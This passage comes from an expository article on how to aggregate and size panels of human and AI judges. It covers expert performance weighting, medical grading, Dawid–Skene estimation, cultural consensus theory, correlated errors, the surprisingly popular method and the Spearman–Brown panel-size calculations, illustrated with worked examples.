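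He counted two experts as agreeing on a quantity if both their ranges contained the true value or both missed it. Across the 40 panels, the average correlation between an expert's agreement with colleagues and statistical accuracy was −0.08, but the relationship differed by panel. The experts who agreed most with the others were the more accurate ones in panels whose members were mostly accurate, and the less accurate ones in panels whose members were mostly inaccurate. The correlation between a panel's general accuracy and the direction of this relationship was 0.68.

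Cooke admits that the result is "hardly surprising". It follows almost directly from his definition of agreement, because if most of a panel's ranges miss the truth, an expert can agree with the majority only by missing it too. The result still matters to anyone who removes judges for disagreeing with the rest, since this removes careless judges from a sound panel but accurate judges from a mistaken one, and nobody can be sure which kind of panel they have without the true answers.

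### Weighting experts by their record

If some true answers are available, a researcher can use them to decide which experts to trust. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes a method Cooke developed for this. Experts answer test questions from their field along with the real questions. Each expert's score is their statistical accuracy multiplied by a measure of how informative their ranges are, since anyone can be accurate by giving uselessly wide ranges. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a threshold get no weight, and the researcher chooses the threshold that gives the weighted panel the best score.

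The method can be ruthless. In one study with eight experts, two of them received all the weight, 77% and 23%.

Eggstaff and colleagues tested whether such weights work on new questions. In each of 62 studies, they set the weights using some of the test questions and scored the panel on the rest, repeating this for every possible division of the questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 45 of the 62 studies, and the typical score was about two and a half times as high. The score measures how well judged the ranges are, not how close the best estimate is, but Eggstaff and colleagues reported a comparable advantage in closeness. On the 49 panels that Cooke and colleagues analysed later, performance weights reduced the average error of the pooled median from 3.8 to 2.2.

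Other researchers found less benefit from weighting judges by performance. Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, set the weights using the remaining questions and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily have been chance. Lin and Cheng used the same procedure on 40 studies and found no significant difference.

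Cooke objects that this procedure is biased against his method, and gives the example of a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert had put the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. They have done equally well over all the tosses, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%, which is correct. If one toss that came up tails is removed, the expert who favours heads seems to have done better on the remaining tosses and gets four times the weight of the other. The combined forecast of heads rises to 68%, which leaves only a 32% chance that the missing toss was tails. The same happens in reverse when the missing toss is heads, so the weights always favour the expert who gave the missing result the lower probability.

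The objection is sound, but an expert's weight can depend heavily on a single test question. In the study with eight experts, removing one of the 23 questions could change the leading expert's weight from 77% to 41% or to 100%. Weights this sensitive need many test questions, and a panel that rates the quality of essays or tunes may have none.

### Medical readers

Medical images lie between the two cases. The patient either is or isn't ill, but finding out can be expensive, so researchers often use the majority label of several doctors instead. In 2018 Jonathan Krause and colleagues at Google tested this practice in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and doctors grade its severity from photographs of the back of the eye.

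Krause and colleagues compared majority labels with *adjudicated* grades, for which three retinal specialists graded each photograph separately and then discussed their disagreements until they settled on an answer. Measured against those grades, the majority label of a panel of ophthalmologists detected 83.8% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, missing about one in six, and correctly cleared 98.1% of the other images.

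Majority and adjudicated grades differed most often because of a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, which accounted for 36% of the differences. Flaws in the photograph accounted for another 20% and misclassified bleeding for 16%. Microaneurysms are easy to overlook. Voting gives each opinion equal weight, so if only one doctor in three sees the microaneurysm, that doctor is outvoted. In a discussion, the doctor can point to the spot and the others can look again.

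Adjudicated grades can also be wrong. The specialists all work from the same photograph, so the discussion and the vote will both miss a sign that doesn't show up in it, and a persuasive specialist may talk the others into a mistake. The 83.8% measures how often the majority's grade matched the one specialists reached after a more careful look. To find out how often the majority was right about the patient, researchers would need evidence from outside the photograph, such as a different kind of scan or a later examination.

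### People who rate AI-written text

A chatbot's factual answers can also be checked, although raters often don't have the time. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026), a human annotator marked 136 AI answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with a list of accepted answers. Twelve of the answers were then checked against web sources, and eight of the twelve labels changed. This doesn't give an error rate for the whole set, since most of the answers were never checked that way.

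The corrections also made an AI judge look more accurate. On the 96 answers used to test it, its verdicts matched 86 of the original human labels and 89 of the final ones. Some of its apparent mistakes were therefore mistakes in the human labels.

More worryingly, the text itself may lead many raters to make the same mistake. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024) by having language models write in a more or less assertive tone. People were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive text. Averaging more raters would not remove this error, just as it would not remove the three teachers' preference for long essays.

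The evidence on length is harder to interpret. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared pairs of AI-written texts generated to differ in quality. They preferred the text intended to be better 66.9% of the time. A program that always chose the longer text would have seemed a far better judge, matching the intended order 99.3% of the time.

These figures show that the judges were not simply picking the longer text, or they would have matched the intended order almost every time. But the figures can't show whether the judges succeeded by recognising quality or by favouring length, because the text intended to be better was nearly always longer. So the designers asked some of the judges to compare the pairs again after reversing which text was longer. This did not settle the question, because shortening a good answer or padding a weak one can also change its substance. The designers caution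 that their analysis does not separate a bias towards length from a response to quality.

People do resist some kinds of superficial appeal. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how human and AI evaluators respond to answers altered to include features such as jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Humans chose the sycophantic version about 50% of the time, as expected if flattery had no effect on them, while AI evaluators chose it about 75–85% of the time. The AI evaluators also favoured vague answers more strongly than people did.

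## Whether shared error can be found without the true answer

Statisticians and anthropologists have tried to improve on the plain average, or the majority label, using only the judges' answers. Their methods can often identify a judge who is careless or too ready to say yes. Finding a mistake that most of the panel makes is much harder, and sometimes impossible.

### Estimating each judge's error rates

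Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each judge's error rates when the true answers are unknown, as is often the case when doctors make mistakes in patients' records. Measuring a judge's errors requires the true labels, which can't be worked out without knowing which judges to trust. Their method starts with a guess and then improves the labels and the error rates in turn.

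Suppose three doctors each judge whether 2,000 patients are ill. Half the patients are ill, though the researcher doesn't know this. Each doctor recognises 90% of the ill patients. Doctor A calls 10% of the healthy patients ill, while B and C each do so for 40%. Their mistakes are otherwise unrelated.

The researcher first takes the majority label for each patient, which labels 1,180 patients ill and 820 healthy. The researcher then treats these labels as correct and works out each doctor's error rates. A seems to miss 19% of ill patients and raise a false alarm for 5% of healthy ones. B and C each seem to miss 9% and raise a false alarm for 27.4%.

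These rates give each patient a new probability of being ill. For example, B and C call 225 patients ill whom A calls healthy. The probability that a patient is ill and gets these three verdicts is 0.59 × 0.19 × 0.91 × 0.91, or 0.093, where 0.59 is the share of patients with the label "ill". The probability that a patient is healthy and gets them is 0.41 × 0.95 × 0.274 × 0.274, or 0.029. The probability that each of these 225 patients is ill is therefore 0.093 / (0.093 + 0.029), or 76%.

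In the next round, each of these patients counts as 0.76 of an ill patient and 0.24 of a healthy one. The researcher recalculates the error rates, then the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing.

| Doctors who call the patient ill | Patients | Majority label | Chance of illness, first round | Chance of illness, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 745 | Ill | over 99% | 98% |
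| A and one other | 210 | Ill | 90% | 77% |
| B and C only | 225 | Ill | 76% | 36% |
| A only | 45 | Healthy | 24% | 20% |
| B only or C only | 450 | Healthy | 11% | 4% |
| None | 325 | Healthy | under 1% | under 1% |

By the last round, the estimated error rates match the real ones and B and C no longer outvote A, so the number of correct labels rises from 1,764 to 1,827. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". Here, the estimated chance of illness for the 225 patients takes several rounds to fall below 50%.

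The method helps most when judges make different kinds of mistake. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three annotators labelling each item. When the annotators' error rates differed between the two categories, the method recovered 88.1% of the true labels and majority voting recovered 79.4%. In another simulated population, whose error rates did not depend on the category, the method recovered 88.7% and majority voting 85.4%.

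Even in the favourable example, the researcher cannot tell from the verdicts which group of patients is ill, because the verdicts would fit just as well if "ill" and "healthy" were swapped and every doctor were usually wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that the researcher has to rule this out by assumption, for example that one specified judge says yes more often when the answer is yes than when it is no.

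### Competence from agreement

Anthropologists face the same problem when they ask people about their culture without knowing the answers or who is well informed. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a method, now called cultural consensus theory, that infers both from how often people agree with each other. It defines a person's *competence* as the probability of knowing an answer rather than guessing it. Someone with a competence of 0.7 gets 85% of true-or-false questions right, 70% from knowledge and half of the remaining 30% by guessing.

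If two people both know an answer, they agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree half the time. If M is the share of questions on which they agree, their competences D₁ and D₂ satisfy

D₁ × D₂ = 2M − 1

Two people's answers give only the product of their competences, but three people form three pairs, which is enough to work out each person's competence. The researcher then calculates how probable each answer is, giving more weight to the more competent people.

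Romney and colleagues used this model to calculate the smallest panel needed to answer a set of true-or-false questions. The size depends on the panel's average competence, how probable an answer must be before the researcher accepts it, and how many of the questions must meet that standard.

| Required probability | Share of questions that must reach it | Competence 0.5 | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.7 |
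|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 99% | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99% | well over 30 | 20 | 13 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 29 | 17 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 99% | well over 30 | 23 | 16 |

They tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions. Competence estimated from the students' agreement with one another correlated at 0.93 with competence calculated from their actual scores, and the method found the right answer to 39 of the questions. Using only four of the students, two of them with low competence, it still found 37.

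The only question the 41 students got wrong as a group was whether Burton was the last name of the star of *Spartacus*. Most of them incorrectly said it was. The calculated probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that this answer did not stand out as doubtful. Romney and colleagues concede that "we can never guard against such errors completely". The students' average competence was also slightly higher when estimated from their agreement (0.54) than when calculated from their scores (0.49). Shared mistakes would raise the estimate, but so would a common habit of answering "true" when unsure.

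In another application, 24 people in a Guatemalan town classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, and the method assigned every disease an answer with a probability above 0.9999. One answer, which 20 of the 24 people gave, was that diarrhoea is not contagious. This is a sound finding about local beliefs, but it is often medically wrong because many cases of diarrhoea are infectious.

### How a shared mistake passes for competence

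Both methods assume that, for a given true answer, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probability of a set of verdicts is then the product of the judges' separate probabilities, as in the calculation for the 225 patients. Researchers still commonly build on this assumption, as in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026).

Suppose students X and Y learned from the same faulty textbook. Each gets 70% of true-or-false questions right, and they agree on 90% of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 58%. Student Z used another book, gets 80% right and makes mistakes unrelated to theirs, so Z agrees with each of them on 62%.

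The formula gives 0.80 for the product of X's and Y's competences, and 0.24 for the product of Z's competence and either of theirs. Solving for each student gives a competence of 0.89 for both X and Y and 0.27 for Z, which implies that X and Y each get 95% of questions right and Z gets 63%. Z, the best student, therefore appears to be the worst.

When X and Y both disagree with Z, the method gives their answer a 99.5% probability of being right, but it is right in only 39% of such cases. X and Y are both right and Z is wrong on 13% of all questions, while they are both wrong and Z is right on 20%.

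Knowing the correct error rates would not solve the problem. A researcher who knew that the students get 70%, 70% and 80% of questions right, but treated their mistakes as unrelated, would give X and Y's answer a 58% probability and still choose wrongly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar case with three AI judges, two of which share training data and prompts.

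Adding judges can reveal the influence of the shared textbook. Suppose a fourth student, W, is as good as Z and also makes unrelated mistakes. From the agreement among X, Z and W, the researcher can calculate that X gets 70% of the questions right. The same calculation for Y also gives 70%. If X and Y made unrelated mistakes, they should agree on 58% of questions, so their 90% agreement suggests a shared source of error. With only three students, there are three rates of agreement and three unknown competences, so no rate is left over to check the result.

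Romney and colleagues use a broader check of this kind, testing whether a single shared set of answers can explain the agreement between all pairs of judges. It could explain the agreement on questions about contagion, but not on which diseases need "hot" or "cold" remedies. The researchers concluded that people in the town had no coherent set of beliefs about which remedies were needed.

But if all four students had used the faulty textbook, every pair would agree too often, so no pair would stand out and the students would look competent. The check works only when some members of the panel share a mistake and others don't.

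Recent methods that allow for related mistakes have the same limitation. The Ising model represents the tendency of particular pairs of judges to give the same answer whatever the truth is. *CARE* (2026), also designed for AI judges, separates quality from other influences that affect several judges at once, and gives conditions under which this is possible without true labels. One version takes the dominant pattern in the judges' scores to be quality, so for the three teachers who rewarded length, it would treat length as quality.

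### Asking judges to predict other people's answers

People who know the answer to a trick question often know that most others will get it wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this knowledge in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give the same one. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

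Prelec and colleagues' main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. They imagine that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% if it were. In the example, people know these percentages but not which case is real.

Suppose people start by thinking the two cases are equally likely, and each treats their own inclination to say yes or no as evidence. For someone inclined to say yes, the probability that Philadelphia is the capital is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. This person predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%, of people will say yes. For someone inclined to say no, the probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, and the prediction is 66%. Since 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, the average prediction is 73%. Only 60% say yes, so "no" is surprisingly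 popular, and it is correct.

Real answers can follow this pattern. The capital of Washington state is Olympia, but when people were asked whether it is Seattle, 68% said yes, and respondents predicted on average that 89% would say yes.

People's predictions of how others will answer supply information that votes and confidence do not. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two imaginary questions. On each, two-thirds of people answer yes with 67% confidence and one-third answer no with 83% confidence. The right answer is no to one question and yes to the other, because people started with different background knowledge on each, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence could get both right.

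Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for the state capital questions, which suited the method because each asked whether a state's largest city was its capital. It was only 14% for general knowledge, although the researchers had chosen those questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half. Most predictions in that study were between 40% and 60%, which left little room for surprise.

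The surprisingly popular method did worse on a real forecasting task. In *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018) asked people each week who would win that week's American football games, and used the answers of those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. Majority voting was right in 172.5 of 256 games, counting ties as half. The surprisingly popular method was right in 170. Their *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* gives this last figure, correcting a coding error in the original count of 174.

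Small differences can mislead. In one game, participants expected 20% of people to pick the Cleveland Browns and 22% did, so the method picked the Browns, who lost. The group had 12 to 33 members each week, so this two-point difference was smaller than one person's vote.

The method also fails if nobody on the panel has the better evidence. Each of the three teachers who rewarded length would expect colleagues to give the padded essay a high mark, and they would, so the result would not be surprising. The method is more useful when a minority sees what others miss. For example, a doctor who spots a microaneurysm may well predict that most colleagues will overlook it.

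Prelec and colleagues also assume that people's private evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2021) relaxes this assumption but still requires most people's evidence to be nearly independent. The paper warns that this would not hold if everyone relied on the same few news sources. It also notes that the surprisingly popular method has a general guarantee only for questions with two possible answers.

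Their own method handles more answers by asking people for the probability of each one and for the average probabilities they expect others to give. They tested it on 199 participants who placed digital artworks in one of four price ranges. It missed by 1.25 ranges on average, compared with 1.50 for majority voting. But picking a range at random would also miss by 1.25 on average if the true prices were spread evenly over the four. The participants may have known too little for any method to help.

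### What outside information adds

A researcher who has the true answers to some items can measure shared error directly, from the correlation between the judges' errors. For true-or-false questions, Romney and colleagues' model predicts that people's answers will correlate but that their records of right and wrong will not. If nearly everyone gets some of the questions wrong, those records will correlate too.

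Checking a panel against known outcomes does not take many items. With fifty scans, the ten radiologists' correlation of 0.81 with the disease would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.69 to 0.89, which rules out the 0.93 expected from their reliability alone.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* explains that known error rates also allow some corrections without assuming that judges err independently. Suppose check items show that a doctor calls 90% of ill patients ill and 10% of healthy patients ill. If the doctor calls 42% of a new group ill, the true share is (0.42 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 40%, whether or not other doctors make the same mistakes. But the correction fails if the doctor's error rates are different in the new group, for example because its scans are harder to read.

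Check items add little work when their answers already exist, since each judge only rates a few more items. The main risk is that items with known answers are easier than the rest. The answers must also come from outside the panel. The near-unanimous check items in ChaosNLI could catch careless workers but not a mistake that almost everyone makes. Cooke's performance weights also depend on check items, and they can only change how much each expert already on the panel counts.

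If no true answers are available, a researcher can recruit a second panel with different training. Suppose ten ultrasound readers judge the same patients as the ten mammogram readers, and the two groups have equally large but unrelated shared errors. Only the disease then links the two panels' averages, which correlate at 0.3/0.46, or 0.65. The square root of 0.65 is 0.81, which is the correlation of each panel's average with the disease, so the researcher learns the panels' validity without a biopsy. Two panels of mammogram readers would correlate at 0.87. Fifty patients would usually be enough to show the difference between 0.65 and 0.87, and would require five hundred extra ratings.

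The calculation overstates validity if the two panels share some of their errors. Prelec and colleagues found a shared error when they asked gallery professionals and graduate students with no art training whether each of 90 works was worth more than $30,000. Both groups leaned heavily towards low prices, probably because both knew that expensive works are rare. For a work worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of answering correctly, but the professionals' majority answer was right only 10% of the time. Agreement with the students would have made the professionals' wrong answers look valid.

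Panels of AI judges can share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider. A gap between two human panels can also be hard to interpret, because it may reflect only a difference in taste.

Investigating some of the study's own items, for example by biopsy, can reveal a mistake that every judge makes. Some of these items have to be chosen at random from those on which the judges were unanimous, because a mistake shared by the whole panel produces agreement. Investigation is expensive, but limiting it to disputed items, as specialists do when they settle disputed grades by discussion, would miss these shared mistakes. If a panel is wrong on 5% of its unanimous verdicts, a researcher has to investigate about 60 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

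## How many judges a study needs

Reducing shared error takes outside evidence or a different kind of judge. Individual error is easier to reduce, because it shrinks as a study adds judges, and a researcher can work out in advance how many to recruit.

### Solving for panel size

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a panel from the reliability of a single judge. To plan a study, a researcher uses it in reverse. If r is the single-judge reliability and R is the panel reliability the study needs, solving for the number of judges gives

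k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

The table gives the results, rounded up to whole judges.

| Single-judge reliability | R = 0.50 | R = 0.75 | R = 0.80 | R = 0.90 | R = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 27 | 36 | 81 | 171 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 36 | 76 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 21 | 45 |
| 0.39 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.59 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

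The 0.59 row fits the word pairs in WordSim-353, and the 0.39 row fits a large set of creativity ratings of people's drawings. The number of judges needed is proportional to R/(1 − R), where R is the target. This ratio is 9 for a target of 0.90 and 99 for 0.99, so raising the target from 0.90 to 0.99 takes eleven times as many judges, whatever they are rating.

Reliability targets are partly a matter of convention. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, cite a rule of thumb from psychological testing under which 0.75 or more is excellent, but under the guidelines that *PainterBench* follows, 0.75 is only good. The square root of the reliability, R, is the correlation between the panel's averages and the consensus values, so reliabilities of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90 correspond to correlations of 0.71, 0.87 and 0.95.

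The formula predicts the reliability of larger panels well. In *How many raters do I need?*, DeBruine repeatedly drew random samples of 5 to 50 people from 2,513 who had rated the attractiveness of faces. Samples of five had a median reliability of 0.73, which implies 0.35 for one judge. From that figure, the formula predicts 0.84 for ten people, 0.89 for fifteen and 0.96 for fifty, and the observed medians were 0.85, 0.89 and 0.96. But one in ten samples of five had a reliability below 0.58, so an estimate of r from a handful of people may be poor.

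### The error in one item's average

Reliability describes a whole set of items. The standard error shows how far to trust the average for a single item, such as one close to a pass mark. If single ratings of the item have a standard deviation of σ, the square-root rule gives a standard error of σ/√k for k judges, so halving it takes four times as many judges.

A set of averages can be reliable even when each one is imprecise. In *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026), 921 people rated from 0 to 6 how strongly various properties apply to various words. When the words appeared alone, the averages of eight people's ratings had a reliability of 0.84. Their standard error was still 0.6 of a point, so a 95% confidence interval for any one average extends about 1.2 points either way. Halving the standard error to 0.3 would take 32 judges.

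Comparing two items takes even more judges because both averages contain error. If two of these words differ by half a point, a study would need about 93 judges per word for the difference to be twice its standard error.

### When items are close in quality

Kolling and colleagues also had people rate the words in sentences, because context changes meaning. For example, "knife" is more strongly associated with harm in a sentence about an injury than in one about chopping vegetables. For each word-property pair, they used one sentence designed to weaken the association and one designed to strengthen it.

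| How the word appeared | Single-judge reliability | Judges needed for 0.90 | Standard error with eight judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 14 | 0.60 |
| In a weakening sentence | 0.27 | 25 | 0.67 |
| In a strengthening sentence | 0.24 | 29 | 0.59 |

Placing the words in strengthening sentences doubled the number of judges needed because it made the items more alike. The average rating rose from 1.78 to 3.36 for weakly associated pairs, but only from 4.47 to 4.98 for strongly associated pairs, which were already near the top of the scale. The variance of the consensus values therefore fell from about 1.9 to 0.9. The standard errors show that people judged the words in these sentences just as precisely as they judged the words alone.

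This follows from another way of writing the panel-size formula, with V(T) for the variance of the consensus values and V(E) for the variance of individual errors:

k = R/(1 − R) × V(E)/V(T)

The number of judges needed is inversely proportional to V(T), the variance in quality across the systems. Suppose seven judges per system are enough to rank speech systems that range from robotic to nearly human with a reliability of 0.90. If all the systems later sound nearly human, and V(T) falls to a tenth of its earlier value, ranking them with the same reliability takes about 70 judges per system. A panel size that worked in an older study is therefore a poor guide when the systems have become more similar.

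### Estimates for grant review

Grant review shows how much the number of judges needed can depend on which items they score. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually asks about three scientists to score each proposal before a larger group discusses it. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) analysed an experiment in which 412 scientists each scored three of 48 real proposals, so about 26 people scored each proposal.

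For overall merit, they estimated that three reviewers give a reliability of 0.2 and that it would take twelve to reach 0.5, which they regard as a reasonable minimum for choosing which grants to fund. By the panel-size formula, reaching 0.90 would take 108 reviewers. Scores for a proposal's significance were even less consistent and would need 17 to 21 reviewers to reach 0.5.

Erosheva and colleagues found much higher reliability in 2,076 applications covering the full range of quality. It was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. All 48 proposals in the experiment had eventually won funding, half of them only after revision, so they were probably more alike than a typical set of applications.

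To show the effect of a narrow range, Erosheva and colleagues ranked the applications by average score and recalculated the reliability for only the best of them. The estimate was exactly zero for any group smaller than the best 69%. This method exaggerates the effect because it uses the same scores to choose the applications and to measure agreement. Choosing the applications with the best averages makes their averages artificially similar.

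If quality and errors follow bell curves, keeping the best 70% of applications by their three-reviewer averages would reduce the estimated reliability of a single reviewer from 0.34 to about 0.08. New reviewers scoring the same applications would have a reliability of about 0.26. The narrow range would then explain only part of the low figure that Forscher and colleagues found, since their reviewers were new to the proposals. But real scores bunch at the good end more than a bell curve does, so the narrow range may matter more than this calculation suggests.

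Other studies of grant review address different questions. Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, considered how precise each proposal's score should be. They concluded that the precision NIH required would take substantially more than the four reviewers an advisory group had recommended. Snell (2015), in *Menage a Quoi?*, used repeated reviews from a fellowship competition to estimate when another reviewer is no longer worth adding, and settled on five reviewers per application.

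Choosing five reviewers is a judgment about value for money, because reliability keeps rising as reviewers are added. With a single-reviewer reliability of 0.34, a fifth reviewer raises the panel's reliability from 0.67 to 0.72, and a sixth raises it to 0.76. Whether the sixth is worth paying for depends on how serious a wrong decision would be.

### Estimating reliability from a pilot

Researchers rarely know r before they collect ratings, so *PainterBench* estimated it with a pilot. A pool of 50 raters had already scored a collection of 11,075 drawings by people for creativity. Single raters in that collection had a reliability of 0.39, and the average of eight ratings, the typical number per drawing, had a reliability of 0.84. These figures offered a guide, but raters might agree less about drawings by AI models.

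The pilot estimated the reliability of a single judge at 0.33 for creativity. If that were correct, seven judges would meet the target of 0.75. But the estimate was uncertain because it came from only 30 drawings, so the designers repeatedly resampled the drawings and found a lower 95% confidence limit of 0.21. They planned for this figure, which called for twelve judges.

In the main study, agreement between single judges on creativity was only about 0.25, and the averages of twelve judges had a reliability of 0.80. By the Spearman–Brown formula, seven judges would have reached only about 0.70, so using twelve as a precaution was worthwhile. The five extra judges added 15,000 ratings for each of the study's two questions.

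### Ratings per item and people in the pool

A paper that says a study needs "200 raters" may not mean 200 ratings of each item. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), 1,915 people compared recordings from seven speech systems in ten Indian languages. They made more than 120,000 comparisons using 5,357 sentences, or about 22 comparisons per sentence. These were spread over as many as 21 pairs of systems, so on average only one or two people compared any given pair of recordings.

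Anand and colleagues then asked how small the whole pool could be and still give a ranking that had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from all the data. Reaching that level took about 100 listeners with seven systems and about 200 with five. With 200 listeners, it took about 1,000 sentences.

Ranking five systems took more listeners than ranking seven. One likely reason is that swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.90 with five systems, which fails the standard, but to 0.96 with seven, which passes. The standard also allows close systems to change places. In the full results, two systems about five points apart were statistically tied, and with 100 listeners the typical confidence interval was about 21 points wide.

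A large pool of judges is useful even when each item gets few ratings, because people have lasting preferences. If ten listeners judged every sentence and most of them happened to like one system's voice, adding sentences would not correct the result. The error from the choice of listeners shrinks only as more listeners take part.

### More items or more judges

A study with a fixed budget can have many people rate a few items or a few people rate many. If the aim is to estimate a system's average score, more items are better. Suppose K judges rate each of N items, V(I) is the variance in the system's quality from item to item, and judges' errors are independent. The error variance of the system's average score is

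V(I)/N + V(E)/(N × K)

The budget fixes N × K, and therefore the second part. Only more items can reduce the first part. With 1,000 ratings, V(I) = 1 and V(E) = 2, the results are:

| Judges per item | Items | Standard error of the system's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.23 |

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings of machine translation. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents, and three of them assessed every system's version of each document. The researchers drew many smaller studies from these ratings and measured how often the significant differences between systems in one study had the same direction in another. Studies with one rating per translation were consistently more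 stable than studies with two ratings per translation on half as many documents.

They also roughly doubled stability for English–German translation, without more ratings, by having the same translator assess all the systems' versions of a document instead of assigning translations freely. A strict translator then lowers every system's score, so the comparison stays fair. Riley and colleagues caution that their raters were experts and that they had no more than three ratings per translation, so the balance could be different for untrained judges.

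The advice also assumes that more items are available. A hospital with 50 scans of a rare disease can improve its data only by adding readers. A study that uses the average for each item, for example to train a program to predict it, still needs each average to be reliable.

### The "Forest vs Tree" simulation

Other ways of scoring can favour more judges per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulations to find the best balance between the number of items and the number of judges per item when comparing two models. They based the simulations on real judgments of toxic comments, chatbot safety (DICES), offensive posts (D3code) and tweets about jobs.

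For each simulated item, the program draws the proportion of people who would choose each category, then draws K human ratings using those proportions. Model A gives K answers using the same proportions, so it imitates people perfectly. Model B also gives K answers, but with random noise mixed into its proportions. The simulation tests how many human ratings are needed to show that A is better at the usual 5% significance level.

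Pandita and colleagues tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 judges per item, and scored the models in four ways:

- *Accuracy* is how often a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer.
- *Total variation* is the distance between a model's proportions and the human proportions.
- *Wins* is the number of items on which one model's proportions are closer than the other's.
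- *KL divergence* is another distance between proportions, with a heavy penalty for rarely giving an answer that people often give.

The table shows the smallest budget that detected a difference when model B's proportions were 30% noise. The number in brackets is how many judges per item gave the clearest result at that budget.

| Data | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
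| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (200) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (20) | 1,000 (300) |
| Offensive posts | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 2,500 (60) | 1,000 (100) |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 250 (1) | 250 (1) |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 500 (80) | 500 (500) |

For every dataset, at least one way of scoring needed no more than 1,000 ratings. Scoring by proportions usually worked best with far more than ten judges per item, while accuracy usually worked best with one or two.

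When models are scored by accuracy, more items are better than more judges per item, because majority labels hide the difference between the models. Suppose 80% of people call a comment toxic. Model A calls it toxic 80% of the time, and model B, which answers at random 30% of the time, does so 71% of the time. With one answer from each model and one human rating, A matches the human 68% of the time and B 63%. With 25 answers from each model and 25 human ratings, the majority is nearly always "toxic" for both models and the humans, and the gap shrinks from five percentage points to about one. In a simulation based on the toxic comments with a budget of 2,500, A scored higher than B in 86% of tests with one judge per item, 65% with ten and 41% with a hundred, partly because the models often tied.

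The table overstates the case for large panels. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 judges per item covers only eight comments, and 250 ratings with 240 judges per item cover a single tweet. So few items are enough in the simulation because model B's noise is generated the same way for every item. A real model may do well on some kinds of item and badly on others, and a study of one tweet could not detect that.

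The advantage also depends on how a researcher measures success. For total variation, one to eight judges per item gave the narrowest confidence intervals on all five datasets. In the simulation with a budget of 2,500, total variation ranked the models correctly 86% of the time with one judge per item, 77% with ten and 87% with 250. Pandita and colleagues could not afford to collect new ratings to test their recommendations.

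### Numerical ratings and similar models

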